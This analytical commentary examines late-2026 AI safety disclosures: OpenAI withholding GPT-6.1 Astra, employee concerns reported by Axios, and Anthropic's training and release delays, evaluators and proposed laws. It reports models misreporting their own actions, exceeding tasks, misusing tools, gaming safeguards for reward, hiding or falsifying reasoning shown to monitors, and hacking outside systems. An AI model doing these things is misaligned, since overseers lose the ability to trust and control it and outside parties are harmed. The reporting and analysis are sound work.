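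The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always describe its own actions accurately. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model also did worse on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify. Other outlets reported that it sometimes went beyond its task without asking and tried to use external tools in unsafe ways.

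Neither Jain nor the Journal mentioned hacking ability among the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Hacking ability had been the main concern about GPT-6 Astra in August (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But by late September OpenAI was selling that model with a Critical rating, so a similar rating would not have stopped the company from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra.

Jain's reasons still matter for cybersecurity because a skilled hacking model that exceeds its instructions might break into a system nobody told it to touch. If it also misreports its work, its user might not find out. The reasons are also fairly credible because they make poor advertising. Few customers want an assistant that misreports what it has done, and OpenAI made the admission a day before its annual developer conference.

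### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, attributes this to more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates.

With 25 or 30 sources, Axios was probably not relying on one or two disgruntled people, but the number doesn't show how common the view was. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, so even if all the sources worked there, they would be about half a percent of its staff.

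Mills lists cybersecurity with mathematics, science and AI research as fields in which the models had advanced rapidly. Her sources said these advances had made the models difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. She doesn't describe a hacking test or say that hacking skill was the main reason for the employees' fears. Her clearest example of the models' ability is from mathematics, where an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The proof is strong evidence that Anthropic had a much better model than it was selling, but it doesn't show how often that model could break into a well-defended network.

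The employees' main worry was losing control of the models. A model trained by trial and reward may learn to get round a safeguard because doing so earns a higher score. Mills' sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. They also debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

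OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. In the statements Mills quotes, neither company denied that its staff had these concerns.

The public would learn less about the best models if developers kept them internal, since developers normally publish a system card only when they release a model.

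### Three delays at Anthropic

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes new laws and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily, including three delays.

| What Anthropic delayed | Its reason | The main risk |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were below standard | People misuse the model |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | It was still testing the model and strengthening its monitoring and controls | The model acts without authorisation |
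| Pretraining of the next model | It wanted better protection against theft, and better alignment | Both |

Only the third delay has a stated length. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the decision was not a response to any actual or suspected security incident. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

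Some coverage treated the two delays as one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a release delay. The article also quotes Amodei's explanation for the paused releases, that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" he thinks more capable models require. He gives no date for resuming them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports the two delays separately.

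Amodei also distinguishes misuse from loss of control. He thinks the risk that someone uses a model for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back if something looks wrong.

Suppose a company asks a model to find out why last night's backup failed, and the model breaks into the backup supplier's server to read its records. A classifier that looks for harmful requests might not stop this, because the company's request was harmless. Training the model to stay within its instructions doesn't help if a criminal instructs it to break into the same server. Anthropic therefore needs both the classifier and the training, and can't make up for a weakness in one by improving the other.

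According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had reported since July that models under test did things their developers had not intended or had forbidden, and that some intruded on outside systems, so far without significant consequences. Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks because of such incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company presented the November delay as a precaution.

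Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which should make their parameters harder to steal.

### What the public could check

In April, Anthropic named some of the programs in which Mythos Preview found flaws and published enough detail for readers to see the limits of results such as the Firefox exploits. The autumn disclosures contained little that readers could examine in this way.

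Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, the largest number reported for software flaws. Mathur reports that Amodei considered this typical of what AI was finding across the industry. The total covers only Anthropic's systems, and without a breakdown by severity, readers can't tell how many of the issues an attacker could have used. It is also a poor measure of what any particular unreleased model can do.

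The results are missing partly because nobody can test a model before its developer has trained it. The next Claude model hasn't been trained yet, so the six-week delay can't be evidence that it is dangerously good at hacking. The other two delays affect models that already exist, so Anthropic could have published results for those.

Outside testers also had less opportunity to produce results. In late summer, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and gave no date for resuming them, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. It resumed its internal tests after a brief pause.

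Anthropic gave some outsiders more access to the company. In September, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture had embedded evaluators at Anthropic by the end of November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that the evaluators get everything an employee would, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

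METR used such access in a review that lasted from August to October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is a useful outside check on Amodei's claim that progress has accelerated, but it doesn't measure hacking, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

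Without figures, readers will also struggle to judge how badly a shelved model behaved. If customers gave a model a million tasks a day, it would exceed its authority 1,000 times a day at a rate of one in 1,000 tasks, but ten times a day at a rate of one in 100,000. Jain's statement that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" could apply to either rate. To judge the model's behavior, readers would need OpenAI to publish its rate, the corresponding rate for GPT-6 Astra and the rate the company considers acceptable.

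The useful figures for Anthropic's classifiers would be the share of forbidden hacking requests they miss, especially against skilled attackers, and the miss rate the company is willing to accept. Measuring the hacking ability of the models themselves requires tests like those AISI ran on Mythos Preview.

### What the delay cost

Like the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, the delay suggests that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, which in this case comes from theft and misalignment. The more the company gave up by delaying, the stronger this evidence is.

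Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the delay less substantial. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and favours a much longer slowdown. In the project's model, the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

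Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if the company keeps doing it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

These estimates measure progress towards very advanced AI, not lost sales, which could be considerable if a competitor releases a better model during the six weeks. The pause in general releases may cost Anthropic more because it affects existing products, but Amodei doesn't give an amount.

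### The stock-market listing and the call for new laws

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the essay appeared 11 days later and argues that Anthropic's warnings tend to coincide with product launches or fundraising. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date, and only the company will decide when it is satisfied. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing, so it still had new products to sell.

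Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

They could also have known about the delay already, because Anthropic had disclosed it as a business risk in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic presented the same fact as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards. But the prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real. Telling investors that its safety measures could slow it down could have lowered Anthropic's share price, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

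The laws Amodei proposes could also help Anthropic against its rivals. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess their models' risks, accept independent testing and let evaluators work inside the company. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the government could block training or release. Anthropic can easily afford to comply, but a smaller company trying to catch up would face similar costs with much less money.

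Tech Trenches also points to a draft bill that Anthropic had privately circulated in Congress and that leaked in October. Under that draft, the government could halt a model only by going to court over an imminent disaster. Those rules were weaker than the ones Amodei proposed publicly six weeks later.

Amodei acknowledged in September that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. He replied to another critic by listing decisions that he said had cost the company something, including delaying Mythos, supporting SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz discusses this reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks that circumstances forced several of the decisions.

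The proposals could be necessary even if they burden Anthropic's rivals. They would restrict Anthropic as well, and some don't favour a large established company. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he thinks a developer that complies with the new rules should still be liable if its carelessness causes harm. Lifland, who thinks the essay is too weak, supports the risk assessments, the testing, the embedded evaluators and the power to block models.

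The listing may have more effect on what Anthropic does next. The Week quotes the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who recalls how Facebook came under pressure to deliver profits after its own listing and asks whether Amodei will sacrifice safety for quarterly sales growth. Anthropic will face a similar choice in January, because it has promised to extend the delay then if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. The embedded evaluators could help outsiders judge that decision if Anthropic lets them publish the evidence for it.
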